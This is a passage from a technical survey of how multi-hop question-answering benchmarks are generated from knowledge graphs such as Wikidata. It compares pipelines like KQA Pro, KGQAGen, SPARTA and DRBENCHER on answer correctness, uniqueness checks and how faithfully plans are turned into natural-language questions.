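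Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then reworded the sentences. They saw each sentence with a flowchart of its program and wrote a more natural version without changing the meaning. They could also mark a question as confusing, which removed it from the dataset. Five other workers checked each new version and rated its fluency from 1 to 5. The team rejected a version if more than two of the five thought the meaning had changed, its average rating was below 3, or it was almost identical to the original sentence.

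The flowchart probably helped a lot with long questions, since workers could follow the steps without having to parse the sentence. But the rule on meaning is fairly lenient, because a question is kept even if two of the five checkers thought its meaning had changed. In a separate test, experts who searched the graph by hand agreed with the stored answer on 97.5% of 200 questions, so not many of the surviving questions can be badly wrong.

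A language model trained to translate questions into KoPL programs answered 90.6% of the test questions correctly, and one trained to write SPARQL answered 89.7%. The best model trained without programs or queries reached 35%. Training on plans greatly improved accuracy, but the choice of language had very little effect, so the case for KoPL is mostly that people can read and correct it more easily.

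### Answers computed by code

Some questions need arithmetic beyond counting and comparing. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) computes answers with short pieces of code that take values from the graph. It looks for entities with suitable numbers, such as mountains with a known height, and matches each one with a formula. The code calculates the answer before a language model writes a question that describes the entity without naming it. The 354 generated questions use 129 templates, covering topics such as population density, compound interest and the boiling point of water at altitude.

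The running example is a question about the air pressure on Mount Fuji. A solver has to work out from the clues that the mountain is Fuji, look up its height, and calculate the pressure at that height.

The height is 3,776 metres. A common formula, which assumes that the air gets steadily colder with altitude, is

P = 1013.25 × (1 − 0.0065h / 288.15)^5.256,

where *h* is the height in metres and *P* is the pressure in hectopascals. For Fuji it gives about 635. A simpler textbook formula assumes the same temperature all the way up,

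P = 1013.25 × e^(−h / 8435),

and gives about 648. The two results are about 2% apart, which is as much error as Lee and colleagues allow when they mark a numerical answer. A solver who identifies the mountain, finds the right height and calculates correctly could still lose the point by choosing the other formula. Code makes the answer exact and repeatable, but the question has to make clear which calculation it wants.

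Lee and colleagues rerun the code for each question and discard the question if the answer has changed. The same code run on the same stored values should give the same result, so this check can catch a mix-up in the records but not a value that was wrong from the start. Human reviewers found incorrect or outdated data in 30 of the 354 questions. Of these, 22 were about finance, where figures come from company filings and change every quarter. The team suggests rerunning the code on current values instead, which would be a much more useful test.

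### Plan first or question first

In all these pipelines, the program or query comes before the final question. The generator KGQAGen instead has a language model write a question, an answer and a SPARQL query together from some facts in the graph, and a program then runs the query.

If the plan comes before the question, the stored answer is copied from what the plan returned on that snapshot, so nobody has to check that the two agree. The remaining risk is that a language model may turn a correct plan into a question that means something else.

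If the question comes first, running the query tests the model's proposed answer. Suppose a model wrote the Ronan question and answered "Wright and Gerwig", having overlooked Anderson's film with the cameo. A correct query would return three names, revealing the omission. The generator could then correct the answer or discard the question.

The test is weaker when the same mistake affects both the answer and the query, which is quite possible when one model writes them together. A model that read "at least three" as "more than three" could leave Uma Thurman out of its answer and also write a query that excludes her. The wrong answer would then match the query's result and pass the test.

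So in either order, the stored answer can match the query even if the question means something different. The question-first order allows more variety, because the model can write any question that SPARQL can express, while a plan-first generator like that of Ji and colleagues is limited to its operations and schema.

Ji and colleagues also write that the graph "ensures the correctness and completeness of the answers". This is true only relative to the graph. One of their sample questions asks for actors who have starred in both a Martin Scorsese film and a Tarantino film, and the paper lists seven: Robert De Niro, Leonardo DiCaprio, Harvey Keitel, Jonah Hill, Brad Pitt, Margot Robbie and Ray Liotta. Rosanna Arquette is missing, although she was in Scorsese's *After Hours* and Tarantino's *Pulp Fiction*. The cause may be a missing link in the graph, or an error in the run or in the paper's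 table. A solver that correctly included her would fail an exact match against the list.

### When a plan returns nothing

Many sensible plans return an empty set. If a program picks two directors at random and looks for actors who have worked with both, it will usually find nobody, and each extra filter makes an empty result more likely. Discarding these plans is easy but wasteful.

Ji and colleagues reduce the waste by choosing entities more carefully. For each blank in a template, their program samples some candidates, such as 50 films, and a small language model, GPT-5-nano, picks the ones most likely to give a non-empty answer. The model also fills in values such as years. The team reports that this substantially improved the success rate but gives no figure.

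The language model can't corrupt the answer at this stage, because the program still computes it from the graph, but it may affect which questions get made. A model can only guess that two people have worked together if it has learned something about them, so it will probably pick famous people more often. A solver is also most likely to know about famous people from memory.

*SPARTA* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) repairs the plan instead. It uses the query language SQL to generate questions about basketball, films and medicine from a relational database, which stores facts in tables. The method doesn't depend on tables, so it should also work on a graph.

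A language model writes each SQL query in stages, and a program runs every stage immediately. Simple queries grow one clause at a time. For a question with several hops, the model writes the innermost query first and then wraps further queries around it, so that each part can run before the next one depends on it. If a new condition leaves no results, the repair has three steps:

1. The program removes conditions, starting with the latest, until the query returns something.
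2. It takes one row from those results as an example of what the full query could have found.
3. A tool for tracing query results works out which condition eliminated that row, and the language model rewrites only that condition.

In their example, the condition that blocked the results was a salary above 800,000, and the model lowered the threshold to 600,000.

The faulty Ronan filter shows how this would work on a graph. With "count > 2", the plan returns nothing. Without the filter, it returns 30 directors, and the program might take Joe Wright as its example. His count is 2, so the filter must have eliminated him, and the model could change the condition to "count ≥ 2".

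The repair changes the question to fit the data, which is fine as long as the question is worded afterwards. But thresholds like 600,000 then come from the contents of the database rather than from anything a person wanted to know.

A query can also return results and still not make a sensible question. Park and colleagues give the example of a query for players who were not born in Chicago or not born in Dallas, which returns every player because nobody was born in both cities. A generator that fills fixed templates with arbitrary conditions can easily produce queries like this.

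For this reason, three graduate students who could read SQL checked and corrected the finished questions. Because they didn't have to work out the answers, 3,300 questions took them 1,493 minutes, or about 27 seconds each. Writing questions by hand for HybridQA, an earlier dataset of questions about tables and text, took about two minutes each.

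## Choosing the facts and controlling which answers fit

The number of answers a plan returns depends largely on which entity the program started from, called the *seed entity*, and which facts it collected around that entity. In the Monaco question, the seed was the 1986 race, and the program looked for facts that fit only that race.

### Where the seeds come from

Many of Wikidata's items are records of academic articles, so choosing items at random would produce few questions that anyone would want to ask. Researchers therefore start from a narrower pool, and each way of narrowing it favours certain subjects.

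Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, describe KGQAGen, the generator that has a language model write the question, answer and query together. They drew 16,000 seeds from Wikipedia's Vital Articles, editors' lists of the most important subjects for an encyclopedia to cover. They chose these lists for their breadth, but 42.3% of the finished questions are about the arts and 17.3% about astronomy. Wikidata's many uniform records of artworks and stars may be easier to turn into questions, though the choice of seeds could also have contributed.

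For questions about places, Lee and colleagues use only seeds with at least 20 sitelinks, which usually means Wikipedia articles in about 20 languages. This removes mountains and bridges that are known only locally. A seed also needs a number to calculate with, such as a height, and at least three usable clues, so well-documented places are more likely to qualify. The other four subject areas have no sitelink minimum. The finance questions instead start from companies that file reports with the US financial regulator, which excludes most of the world's firms.

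Chenene and colleagues control for fame more directly. They give each eligible item *e* a long-tail score,

L(e) = (1 − r(d(e)) + r(q(e))) / 2,

where *d(e)* is the number of links pointing to the item, *q(e)* is the number in its identifier, and *r* is the percentile rank among eligible items, from 0 to 1. Having few incoming links raises the score. So does a high identifier, because Wikidata numbers items in the order of their creation and many well-known subjects came early. Elvis Presley, for instance, is Q303. With invented ranks, the score works like this:

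| Item | Rank by incoming links | Rank by identifier | L(e) | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early item, many links | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | popular (below 0.33) |
| Late item, many links | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | moderate (0.33 to 0.66) |
| Late item, few links | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | rare (0.66 and above) |

The team samples seeds from all three bands. The score is only a rough guide to fame. A singer who had her first hit last year would have a very high identifier, so she could not score much below 0.5, however many items linked to hers. The team also reserves some places for seeds that have descriptions only in Arabic, Russian or Chinese.

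### Why heavily linked entities cause trouble

Chenene and colleagues exclude any seed with more than 500 incoming or 100 outgoing links. This rules out the 24 Hours of Le Mans, for example, because 2,331 entities in the snapshot took part in it.

One problem with well-connected entities, as Zhang and colleagues point out, is that a few hops can reach thousands of others, most of them only loosely related to the starting entity. Even if every entity had just 15 neighbours, three hops could reach more than 3,600, and a country has far more than 15.

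Famous entities are also a problem because they are easy to guess. *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generated 544 difficult search questions using only entities with few incoming links. In BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions that people wrote, the hidden entities next to the answer had far more incoming links than those in LoHoSearch, probably because people tend to choose things they have heard of.

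Heavily linked entities still make good clues. The condition "sport: auto racing" matches 16,593 entities, so the solver has to combine it with something else. Chenene and colleagues therefore set much looser limits for entities that appear along the way than for seeds, at 20,000 incoming and 2,000 outgoing links. Le Mans can't be a seed, but it is a hidden entity in the Monaco question.

The number of neighbouring entities that the program can describe predicts whether a question can grow to the required size better than the number of facts about the seed does. The team scored each measure by how often it ranked a successful seed above a failed one, where chance would give 0.5. The number of usable facts about the seed scored 0.66 in one study and 0.69 in another. The number of neighbours that the program could go on to describe, after choosing the first facts, scored 0.88 and 0.81. In the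 first study, all 70 runs with no such neighbour failed. Questions therefore tend to come from parts of Wikidata where the neighbours also have good records, such as sport.

### KGQAGen's growth loop

KGQAGen gathers facts around a seed in a loop:

1. The program takes a random sample of about 15 of the seed's neighbours, along with the triples that connect them to it.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads the triples and judges whether they are enough for a specific, unambiguous question that takes at least two hops.
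3. If they are not, the model lists the entities most worth exploring.
4. The program samples 10 to 15 neighbours of each listed entity, adds the new triples to the collection, and goes back to step 2.

If Gₜ is the collection of triples after *t* rounds and Cₜ is the list of entities to explore, then

Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ ∪ Sample(Cₜ).

Sampling keeps each round small, and the model chooses which entities to explore next. In the paper's example, the seed is the Nobel Prize and the first sample includes the Nobel Peace Prize, Alfred Nobel and Norway. The instructions favour specific people, events and awards over broad entities such as countries, so the model should explore the Peace Prize or Alfred Nobel next. Once it has enough facts, the model stops exploring and writes the question.

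One of the worked examples in the instructions has four facts about Karakalpakstan, a region of Uzbekistan: its capital, a neighbouring region, its official language and its country. These facts are insufficient because each is a single step from the region and no two combine into a question. The entities to explore are the capital, the neighbouring region and the language, but not Uzbekistan.

One example of sufficient facts concerns Johann Martin Schleyer, who invented the language Volapük. The question asks which Nobel Peace Prize nominee also founded the International Volapük Academy. It is an intersection of two conditions, but the triples name only one founder of the academy, so a solver can identify him without the Nobel Prize clue. Another example describes an astronomy journal by its publisher, its editor and the journal it replaced, and the last clue is enough to identify it. If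 the examples that teach the model what to write have unnecessary clues, many of the generated questions probably do too.

The model also sees only a sample of the facts, so it can't tell whether something outside the sample fits the question too. Running the query on all of Wikidata should reveal any extra answers, and 84.5% of the accepted questions have exactly one answer. But the check misses some. In an audit of 300 questions, the team found one about a mathematician who gave his name to a principle. The stored answer was Dirichlet, though many other mathematicians fit.

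### Conditions as sets of candidates

Chenene and colleagues leave the model to choose among facts but have code decide which choices are allowed. They treat each condition in a question as a set of candidates. For a property *p* and a set of entities *S*, the set is

R_p(S) = { x : (x, p, y) is in the graph for some y ∈ S }.

This is a *knowledge projection*, which works like the Join operation with the direction of the link fixed. For example, R_location({Circuit de Monaco}) contains everything whose location is the Circuit de Monaco. A condition in the other direction, such as "Jos Verstappen competed in it", uses the same formula with the triple reversed.

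The answer to a question is the set *T* of entities that meet every condition on the answer. At first, the Monaco question has two:

T = R_location({Circuit de Monaco}) ∩ R_part of({1986 championship}).

The first set contains the Monaco races of many years, and the second contains the 16 races of the 1986 season. Only the 1986 Monaco Grand Prix is in both.

The program makes the question harder by repeating two operations. **SELECT** picks a name in the question to hide, and **EXPAND** replaces that name with a *bundle* of one to three conditions that describe it.

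### Uniqueness and necessity

Every bundle has to pass two tests. Let *s* be the seed, *B* the bundle, and T_B the set of answers to the whole question once the program has added *B*. The first test is *uniqueness*, which the paper calls certification:

T_B = {s}.

The second is *necessity*. For each condition *c* in the bundle, the program removes *c*, keeps everything else, and counts the answers again:

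|T_(B without c)| ≥ 2.

So the seed must be the only answer, and removing any one of the new conditions must allow at least one other answer. The program only has to test removing one condition at a time, because removing more never rules out an answer. The Volapük question would fail the second test, because Schleyer is still the only answer when the Nobel Prize condition is removed.

These tests determine which names the language model can choose from. In the SELECT step, the program discards names with too few usable facts and names that serve only as types, such as "street circuit". It also blanks out each name in turn to see whether a second answer appears. If none does, the name doesn't help identify the seed, and describing it would only make the question longer. The model then picks from at most 20 names or rejects them all.

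In the EXPAND step, the program gathers up to 24 conditions that are true of the chosen entity. It discards those that only one entity meets and those that reveal a person's first name or surname. It then tries the conditions singly, in pairs and in threes. Because 24 conditions give 2,324 possible bundles, the program runs at most 600 queries per step and stops each query as soon as it finds a second answer. It ranks bundles with more conditions first and breaks ties in favor of those whose conditions individually match more entities. The model receives up to 50 bundles and returns the number of the one that makes the most coherent question. It can't add or edit a condition, so a poor choice may make the question awkward but can't change the answer.

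### Hiding the name of the circuit

In the second round, the model chose to hide "Circuit de Monaco" and picked a bundle of two conditions, which define a set of possible venues:

V₁ = R_instance of({street circuit}) ∩ R_sport({auto racing}).

The question then becomes

T = R_location(V₁) ∩ R_part of({1986 championship}).

The candidate sets change as follows.

| Set | Before hiding the name | After hiding the name |
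|---|---|---|
| Possible venues | the Circuit de Monaco | every entity that is both a street circuit (149 in the snapshot) and linked to auto racing (16,593) |
| Events at those venues | Monaco races of all years | races of all years at any of those venues |
| Events of the 1986 championship | the season's races | the season's races |
| Answers | the 1986 Monaco Grand Prix | the 1986 Monaco Grand Prix |

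The bundle passed the necessity test, so removing either condition lets in another race. Without "street circuit", a race at an ordinary track such as Monza can fit. It is more surprising that "sport: auto racing" is necessary. The snapshot must have a second 1986 championship race at a venue recorded as a street circuit, probably the race in Detroit or Adelaide. That venue's record must lack the statement that its sport is auto racing, or give a different value such as motorsport.

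Every venue in the 1986 championship hosted motor racing, so in reality this condition rules out nothing. It passed the test only because of a gap or an inconsistency in Wikidata, which also explains how the program could treat Monaco as the only match when the season had other races on street circuits.

The program repeated these steps until it reached its limit of ten rounds.

| Round | What the program described | Conditions it added | Links in total |
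|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the race itself | location: Circuit de Monaco; part of: 1986 championship | 2 |
| 2 | Circuit de Monaco | instance of: street circuit; sport: auto racing | 4 |
| 3 | 1986 championship | has part: 1986 Belgian Grand Prix | 5 |
| 4 | 1986 Belgian Grand Prix | winner: Nigel Mansell; location: Spa-Francorchamps | 7 |
| 5 | Nigel Mansell | occupation: racing driver; participant in: 24 Hours of Le Mans; award: BBC Sports Personality of the Year | 10 |
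| 6 | Spa-Francorchamps | located in: Province of Liège | 11 |
| 7 | Province of Liège | instance of: province of Belgium | 12 |
| 8 | 24 Hours of Le Mans | sport: endurance racing | 13 |
| 9 | BBC award | winner: Jackie Stewart | 14 |
| 10 | endurance racing | Jos Verstappen competed in it; subclass of: motorsport | 16 |

Only the race has to be unique. After round 7, for example, the clue for the Province of Liège fits all ten Belgian provinces, and a solver can identify the right one only by working out the rest of the question.

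The final graph has ten unknown entities and seven names. The most distant names, Jos Verstappen and motorsport, are six links from the race. The team accepts a graph only if it has grown for at least three rounds and contains a name at least three links from the seed.

### What the two tests guarantee

The program checks whether a condition is necessary only in the round that adds it. The condition should remain necessary in later rounds, because each round replaces a name with a description that the named thing still fits, so the set of matches can only grow. For example, if removing a condition in round 2 would allow a second race to fit the question, that race would still fit if the condition were removed in round 10.

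Names are less safe because, as Chenene and colleagues warn, a later expansion can make an earlier name redundant. This could happen if a new clue repeats the name, because the two clues together might identify the entity even with the name blanked out.

Both properties also hold only in the frozen graph. If an editor added "sport: auto racing" to the venue that is missing it, the same query on a later snapshot would return two races. A solver also doesn't have to use every clue, even if each is necessary. Someone who works out that the Belgian race was Mansell's win at Spa in 1986 can guess Monaco without checking anything else.

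Chenene and colleagues started with 2,160 seeds and obtained 2,003 graphs that passed both tests, a success rate of 93%. They turned these graphs into 1,498 accepted questions. Turning the graphs into English therefore lost 505 candidates, more than three times the 157 lost while growing the graphs. The accepted questions include 227 whose wording drew complaints but whose meaning and answer passed the checks.

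### Where these ideas came from

The method combines ideas from three earlier projects. The projections, and the step that replaces a name with a smaller question, come from *WebShaper* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2025). *WebShaper*'s definition of a projection ignores the direction of a link, so the "father" projection of the 6th Earl of Exeter would contain both his father and his son. Chenene and colleagues fixed the direction.

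Tao, Wu and colleagues collect their facts from the web, where no program can list every match. When they replace a name with a description, a language model checks only that the named thing is of the right type. Their introductory example shows that this is a weak test. It describes the football club Berliner FC Dynamo as an East German team founded in 1966, but Union Berlin and Carl Zeiss Jena were also founded that year. A query on a graph that recorded these founding dates would have returned all three.

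*Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (2025) introduced InfoSeek, which treats a question as layers of constraints. The solver eliminates candidates at each layer until one answer remains at the top. Chains and intersections are special cases of this structure.

The necessity test comes from Zhao and colleagues. In 282 of their 544 questions, they describe the answer with three relations, chosen so that any two leave more than one candidate and all three leave only the answer. The other 262 are built from denser webs of ten entities. For these, the program searches the whole graph for another set of entities that fits the same pattern, and accepts the web only if it finds none. Their graph consists of the hyperlinks between 7.6 million Wikipedia articles, so a candidate is any entity of the right type whose article links to the right page. This makes their uniqueness test stricter, because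 linked entities count as rivals even if they don't have the relation, but it also misses rivals whose articles state the fact without a link. Human annotators confirmed that 70.8% of the finished questions had a single answer. For the rest, they found no second answer but couldn't rule one out.

Skipping the uniqueness query can let ambiguous descriptions through. Lee and colleagues chose clues with unusual relations, such as a city having hosted the 1964 Olympics, and checked questions for ambiguity, but they did not search Wikidata for a second match. Reviewers found 86 errors in their 354 questions, and 24 of these were descriptions that were ambiguous or fitted more than one entity. They list uniqueness queries among their future improvements.

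### Questions with several answers

Questions with a single answer are simple to mark, but many real questions have more than one. Chenene and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't be used to train a model to report several correct answers, or to say that there are none. They suggest removing or changing conditions until the query returns several entities or nothing, and storing that result as the answer.

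Ji and colleagues designed their questions to have many answers. Those without an ambiguous name have 8.8 answers on average, and some have more than 40. The program doesn't need to ensure that only one answer fits, so it stores everything the plan returns. The graph's completeness therefore matters, because a missing fact shortens the answer list.

The filters that Ji and colleagues describe remove plans that return nothing or make no sense, but they don't test whether each step changes the answer. Suppose a plan finds the directors of an actor's films and then keeps those who have won an award. If all of them have won one, a solver can skip the last step and still answer correctly. A necessity test would work here too. The program would run the plan without the step and discard the question if the answer stayed the same.

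### Names with several readings

Half of the 3,600 questions that Ji and colleagues generated include an ambiguous name. The team took these names from Wikipedia's *disambiguation pages*, which list the articles that share a title. The page for "Heat", for example, lists entities from many fields. As with *City of God*, the program runs the same plan for each entity that shares the name. In the paper's diagram, the plan gives a different set of answers for each of three films called *Heat*.

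The choice of condition affects how many readings are useful. Here are three films called *Heat*, with main cast members who have won or been nominated for an Academy Award for acting.

| Film | Winners | Nominees, including winners |
|---|---|---|
| *Heat* (1972) | none | Sylvia Miles |
| *Heat* (1986) | none | Burt Reynolds, Diana Scarwid |
| *Heat* (1995) | Al Pacino, Robert De Niro, Jon Voight, Natalie Portman | the same four |

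All three readings have an answer if the question is about nominees, but only the 1995 film does if it is about winners, so in that case the name's ambiguity doesn't affect the result. Even for that film, the list of winners depends on the exact condition. Wes Studi, who was also in the cast, received an honorary Academy Award in 2019, so a plan that accepts any Academy Award should include him.

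Ji and colleagues want every reading of a question to lead to an answer. Their instructions to human reviewers use the example of which actors in *King Kong* later starred in superhero films. The 1976 version leads to Jeff Bridges and the 2005 version to Andy Serkis, but the 1933 version leads to nobody, so a list of readings that includes it counts as unhelpful. This rule keeps empty sets out of the gold answers, although a careful person answering the question might well mention that nobody from the 1933 cast qualifies.

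Questions have 3.3 readings on average and as many as 14, and the answer can depend on the reading. For "Which genres are shared by Americano and Sleepless in Seattle?", the stored answer is romantic comedy for the 2011 film *Americano* and drama for the 1916 film *The Americano*. The second title differs from the name in the question, so a solver who searches only for exact matches will miss that reading.

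Each question has only one ambiguous name, which keeps the number of readings manageable. With two, the program would have to run the plan for every combination of meanings, or about 11 times if each name had 3.3 meanings.

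## Turning a plan into a natural-language question

Running a plan determines the answer, but solvers see only the question written from the plan. A small error in the wording can change the question's meaning so that the plan's answer no longer fits it. A wording is *faithful* if a careful reader would take it as a request for exactly what the plan computes.

### What the wording must preserve

A faithful wording keeps every condition in the plan and the direction of every relation. "Who was the 6th Earl of Exeter's father?" leads to the 5th Earl, while "Whose father was the 6th Earl of Exeter?" leads to the 7th.

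The question also has to ask for the right type of answer. Chenene and colleagues use seven types. If a description identifies the 1986 Monaco race, for example, their question can ask for the race itself, a year, a quantity such as the number of laps, the drivers who took part, the number of drivers, the youngest driver, or the oldest.

Finally, the question must not change "any" to "all". A Join collects the actors who appeared in any film in a set, but the question can easily be worded as if it asked for actors who appeared in all of them.

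Ji and colleagues include the following plan in their instructions to the model that writes their questions:

1. Find the films Christopher Nolan directed.
2. Find the films Hans Zimmer scored.
3. Keep the films that are in both sets.
4. Find the actors in those films.
5. Count the films for each actor.
6. Keep the actors with at least four.

The six films that pass step 3 are *Batman Begins*, *The Dark Knight*, *Inception*, *The Dark Knight Rises*, *Interstellar* and *Dunkirk*. Michael Caine is in all six, counting a voice role in *Dunkirk*, and Cillian Murphy is in five. No one else in the main casts is in more than three. Every question below is good English, but only the first matches the plan.

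| Wording | What changed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which actors are in at least four of the films that Nolan directed and Zimmer scored? | nothing | Caine, Murphy |
| Which actors are in all the films that Nolan directed and Zimmer scored? | "at least four" became "all" | Caine |
| Which actors are in at least four films that Nolan directed or Zimmer scored? | "and" became "or" | Caine, Murphy, Christian Bale, Johnny Depp and others |
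| Which actors from the films that Nolan directed and Zimmer scored have been in at least four films? | the count covers whole careers | nearly everyone in the casts |
| How many actors are in at least four of the films that Nolan directed and Zimmer scored? | the type of answer | 2 |
| Which actors are in more than four of the films that Nolan directed and Zimmer scored? | "at least" became "more than" | Caine, Murphy |

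Bale qualifies under "or" because he acted in four Nolan films, including *The Prestige*, which Zimmer didn't score. Depp has never acted for Nolan, but Zimmer scored five of Depp's films.

The error in the bottom row is the hardest to catch because the answer is still correct, so comparing answers can't reveal it. The error would change the answer only on a snapshot where some actor had exactly four films.

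The example question that Ji and colleagues give the model has an error of this kind. It asks about movies "collaborated on by" Zimmer and Nolan, which is broader than films Nolan directed and Zimmer scored. *Man of Steel*, which Nolan produced and Zimmer scored, fits the question but not the plan. Counting it doesn't bring any actor up to four films, so the answer doesn't change.

### Fixed grammars

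The safest way to keep the meaning is to let a program write the question by fixed rules. In *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026) needed millions of questions to study how well a second neural network can add facts to a language model. They drew the questions from Wikidata5M, a part of Wikidata with about 4.6 million entities, 822 relations and over 22 million triples.

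Their program starts from a triple and takes a random walk of up to four links. It then builds a phrase from the inside out, wrapping the previous phrase in a new one at each link:

- Marie Curie
- the country of citizenship of Marie Curie
- the head of government of the country of citizenship of Marie Curie

The last link puts "the place of birth of" in front of the third phrase. The question then begins with "What is", or with "Who is" if the walk ends at a person. The answer is Bordères, the birthplace of the French politician François Bayrou.

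The team wrote more than 400 candidate templates by hand, tried them on a sample of triples, and assigned the most suitable one to each of the 822 relations. A program that fills in these templates can't omit a link or add one. If a template misstates its relation, the error appears in every question that uses the template, which at least makes it easier to find than a mistake a language model makes once.

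A faithfully worded question can still have several answers, so Dhankhar and colleagues kept only relations that give each subject a single object. "Place of birth" qualifies because each person has only one, even though many people can share a birthplace. Each remaining relation is a function, and a chain of functions is also a function, so every question has one answer without a query to check uniqueness.

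The Marie Curie example doesn't quite meet this standard. She was born a subject of the Russian Empire and became French by marriage, and France has had many heads of government. Whether these relations have one value depends on the date and on what the graph records.

The restriction also rules out many interesting questions. Films have several actors, and people can have several children or awards, so the Ronan and Nolan questions are impossible. Intersections are also impossible because a walk produces only chains.

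The sentences are also very alike, and a model trained on them may learn the phrasing along with the facts. To test for this, Dhankhar and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rephrase questions from philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering, three subjects they had kept out of training, and scored the reworded questions separately.

### Rewording by people

Before language models could reword program-generated questions well, researchers who wanted more natural ones paid people to do it. KQA Pro's workers used flowcharts as an aid, but two other datasets made the approach common.

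ComplexWebQuestions, from 2018, built its set of about 35,000 questions from simpler ones that people had asked, each paired with a query on Freebase, a knowledge graph that Google has since closed. A program made the query more complex, for example by adding a condition, and added matching words to the question. A question about Saoirse Ronan's films might become "What films has Saoirse Ronan been in and that Joe Wright directed?" A worker might then rewrite this as "Which Saoirse Ronan films did Joe Wright direct?"

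LC-QuAD 2.0, from 2019, has about 30,000 questions with queries for Wikidata and DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Workers turned program-generated text into proper questions, then paraphrased those questions in a second round.

People can tell when a sentence sounds wrong, but a worker who sees only the program's sentence has to guess the meaning if it is garbled. A second round of paraphrasing adds variety, but the meaning can change again because the second worker starts from the first worker's version. If the first worker changed "at least four" to "more than four", even an accurate paraphrase would keep the mistake.

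### Templates first, then a language model

Language models can now do this rewording much more cheaply. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) built *M³-VQA*, a set of 13,125 questions about pictures, most of which also need facts from several Wikipedia articles. They considered three ways of generating questions. Templates filled from Wikidata are accurate but lack variety. Models trained to write questions from text give more variety, but the answers depend heavily on the particular text. Large language models can also write questions, but neither kind of model produced an accurate set of multi-hop questions when Ma and colleagues tried them.

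They therefore had people write templates, used SPARQL to get the answers, and used a language model only to paraphrase some of the resulting questions. One question in the paper is "Which country has the most origin for the cat in the image and Siamese?" It presumably means "Which country did most of these cat breeds come from?" Awkward wording like this can be as hard to interpret as unfaithful wording.

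For the 1,900 questions in which each step depends on the one before, language models instead wrote follow-up questions about an earlier answer. The team discarded any follow-up question whose answer didn't match the original information.

The tests Ma and colleagues describe compared whole methods of generating questions, including finding the answers. They therefore don't show that a model given a finished plan and a computed answer would word the question equally badly.

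### Writing freely from the plan

Most of the newer pipelines give the language model that finished plan and let it write the question from scratch. Ji and colleagues ask GPT-5-mini to explain the plan in a sentence or two and then write one fluent question. The model may use only the names and dates in the plan and must not change any relation. The questions average about 13 words.

Even a carefully worded question can add a condition that is not in the plan. One plan in the instructions finds the companies where the television producer Steven Levitan is a board member, and then their chief executives. The example wording is "Which chief executives lead the companies where Steven Levitan serves on the board?" "Lead" and "serves" are in the present tense, but the plan has no date condition. If Wikidata also lists a former chief executive, the plan could return someone whom the question excludes.

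To vary the questions, Chenene and colleagues have their model write each one in the voice of an invented person, or *persona*, drawn from a published collection. The persona's education determines how formal the question is. This is why the Monaco question includes the remark "I can't quite remember the specifics of the race distance".

The Monaco question omits two details from its graph. In the graph, Nigel Mansell took part in the 24 Hours of Le Mans, an endurance race, and Jos Verstappen competed in endurance racing. The question leaves out Le Mans and says the winner competed in the same "motorsport discipline" as Verstappen, without naming endurance racing. Most readers will think of Formula One, for which both men are best known, and will probably still identify Mansell.

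The other loss is more serious. The graph requires the *circuit's* sport to be auto racing, but in the question "motor" describes the *race*. The condition on the circuit had passed the necessity test, so the question as worded has at least two answers, even in the snapshot used to certify it. The 1986 races in Detroit and Adelaide had 63 and 82 laps, so a solver who chose either race would not answer 78.

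A general drawback of the necessity test is that when every condition is needed to rule out other answers, losing any one of them in the wording lets another answer in. A question with a few redundant clues would be more likely to still have only one answer. Chenene and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human estimate of how much information their wording step loses.

### Facts that the wording changed

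Lee and colleagues give the clearest examples of failure because human reviewers compared the generated questions with the underlying facts. Their pipeline, DRBENCHER, uses a language model first to turn chains of Wikidata facts into clues and then to combine the clues into a question.

The model sometimes worded a relation more strongly than Wikidata does. The property "found in taxon" links a chemical compound to a species in which it has been detected, but the model worded it as "produced by". A drug can turn up in a patient's blood without the patient having made it, so a solver who took the wording literally could rule out the right compound. Overstatements of this kind account for seven errors in the biochemistry questions.

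Reviewers found four errors in which a property was attached to the wrong entity. In one case, the Nufenen Pass in Switzerland lies in the Lepontine Alps, which share a boundary with the Uri Alps, but the question described the pass itself as sharing a boundary with the Uri Alps. Leaving out the middle step works for some relations, such as location, because a village in a Swiss canton is also in Switzerland. It doesn't work for borders. Paris is in France, which borders Spain, but Paris does not border Spain. A solver who believed the clue might choose the nearby Furka Pass, which does lie on the boundary with the Uri Alps. The error also removed a hop, because the solver no longer had to identify the Lepontine Alps.

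In one question, the model called two unrelated capes "twin headlands", a relationship that none of the extracted facts supported. In other questions that compared two entities, it gave one entity's property to the other.

Lee and colleagues used a program to reject any clue that did not match a triple in the chain or lacked support in the Wikipedia article. But this check came before the model wrote the question, so it could not catch anything the model added while writing. The later checks covered the calculation, leaked names and ambiguity, but did not compare the finished question with the clues.

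Two reviewers also disagreed about what counts as a distortion, giving different verdicts on 38 of the 159 questions they both judged. Of these disagreements, 25 involved a possible invention or factual error by the model. For example, whether a compound is "naturally sourced" from a plant depends on how strictly one reads the phrase.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is a text search. Lee et al. and Chenene et al. both reject a question if it contains the answer or the name of a hidden entity. The search takes little compute and reliably catches exact matches, but it can miss a description that gives the name away. For example, a question that hides "Circuit de Monaco" but mentions "the principality's famous street race" would pass.

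To catch subtler problems, Chenene and colleagues use a second call to a language model as a critic. The critic receives a numbered list of the graph's relations, the proposed question, the requested type of answer and the hidden answer. It checks that the question includes every condition, has no leaks or shortcuts, and reads naturally. It must quote evidence for each complaint, and it may suggest only rewording or rearranging facts already in the graph. The writer can then revise the question once.

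The list of relations should make a missing condition easy to spot, but the critic didn't prevent the losses in the Monaco question. They may have happened in a later pass, which rewrote the openings of 1,443 of the 1,498 accepted questions. A model checked each rewrite, and the pass removed no questions.

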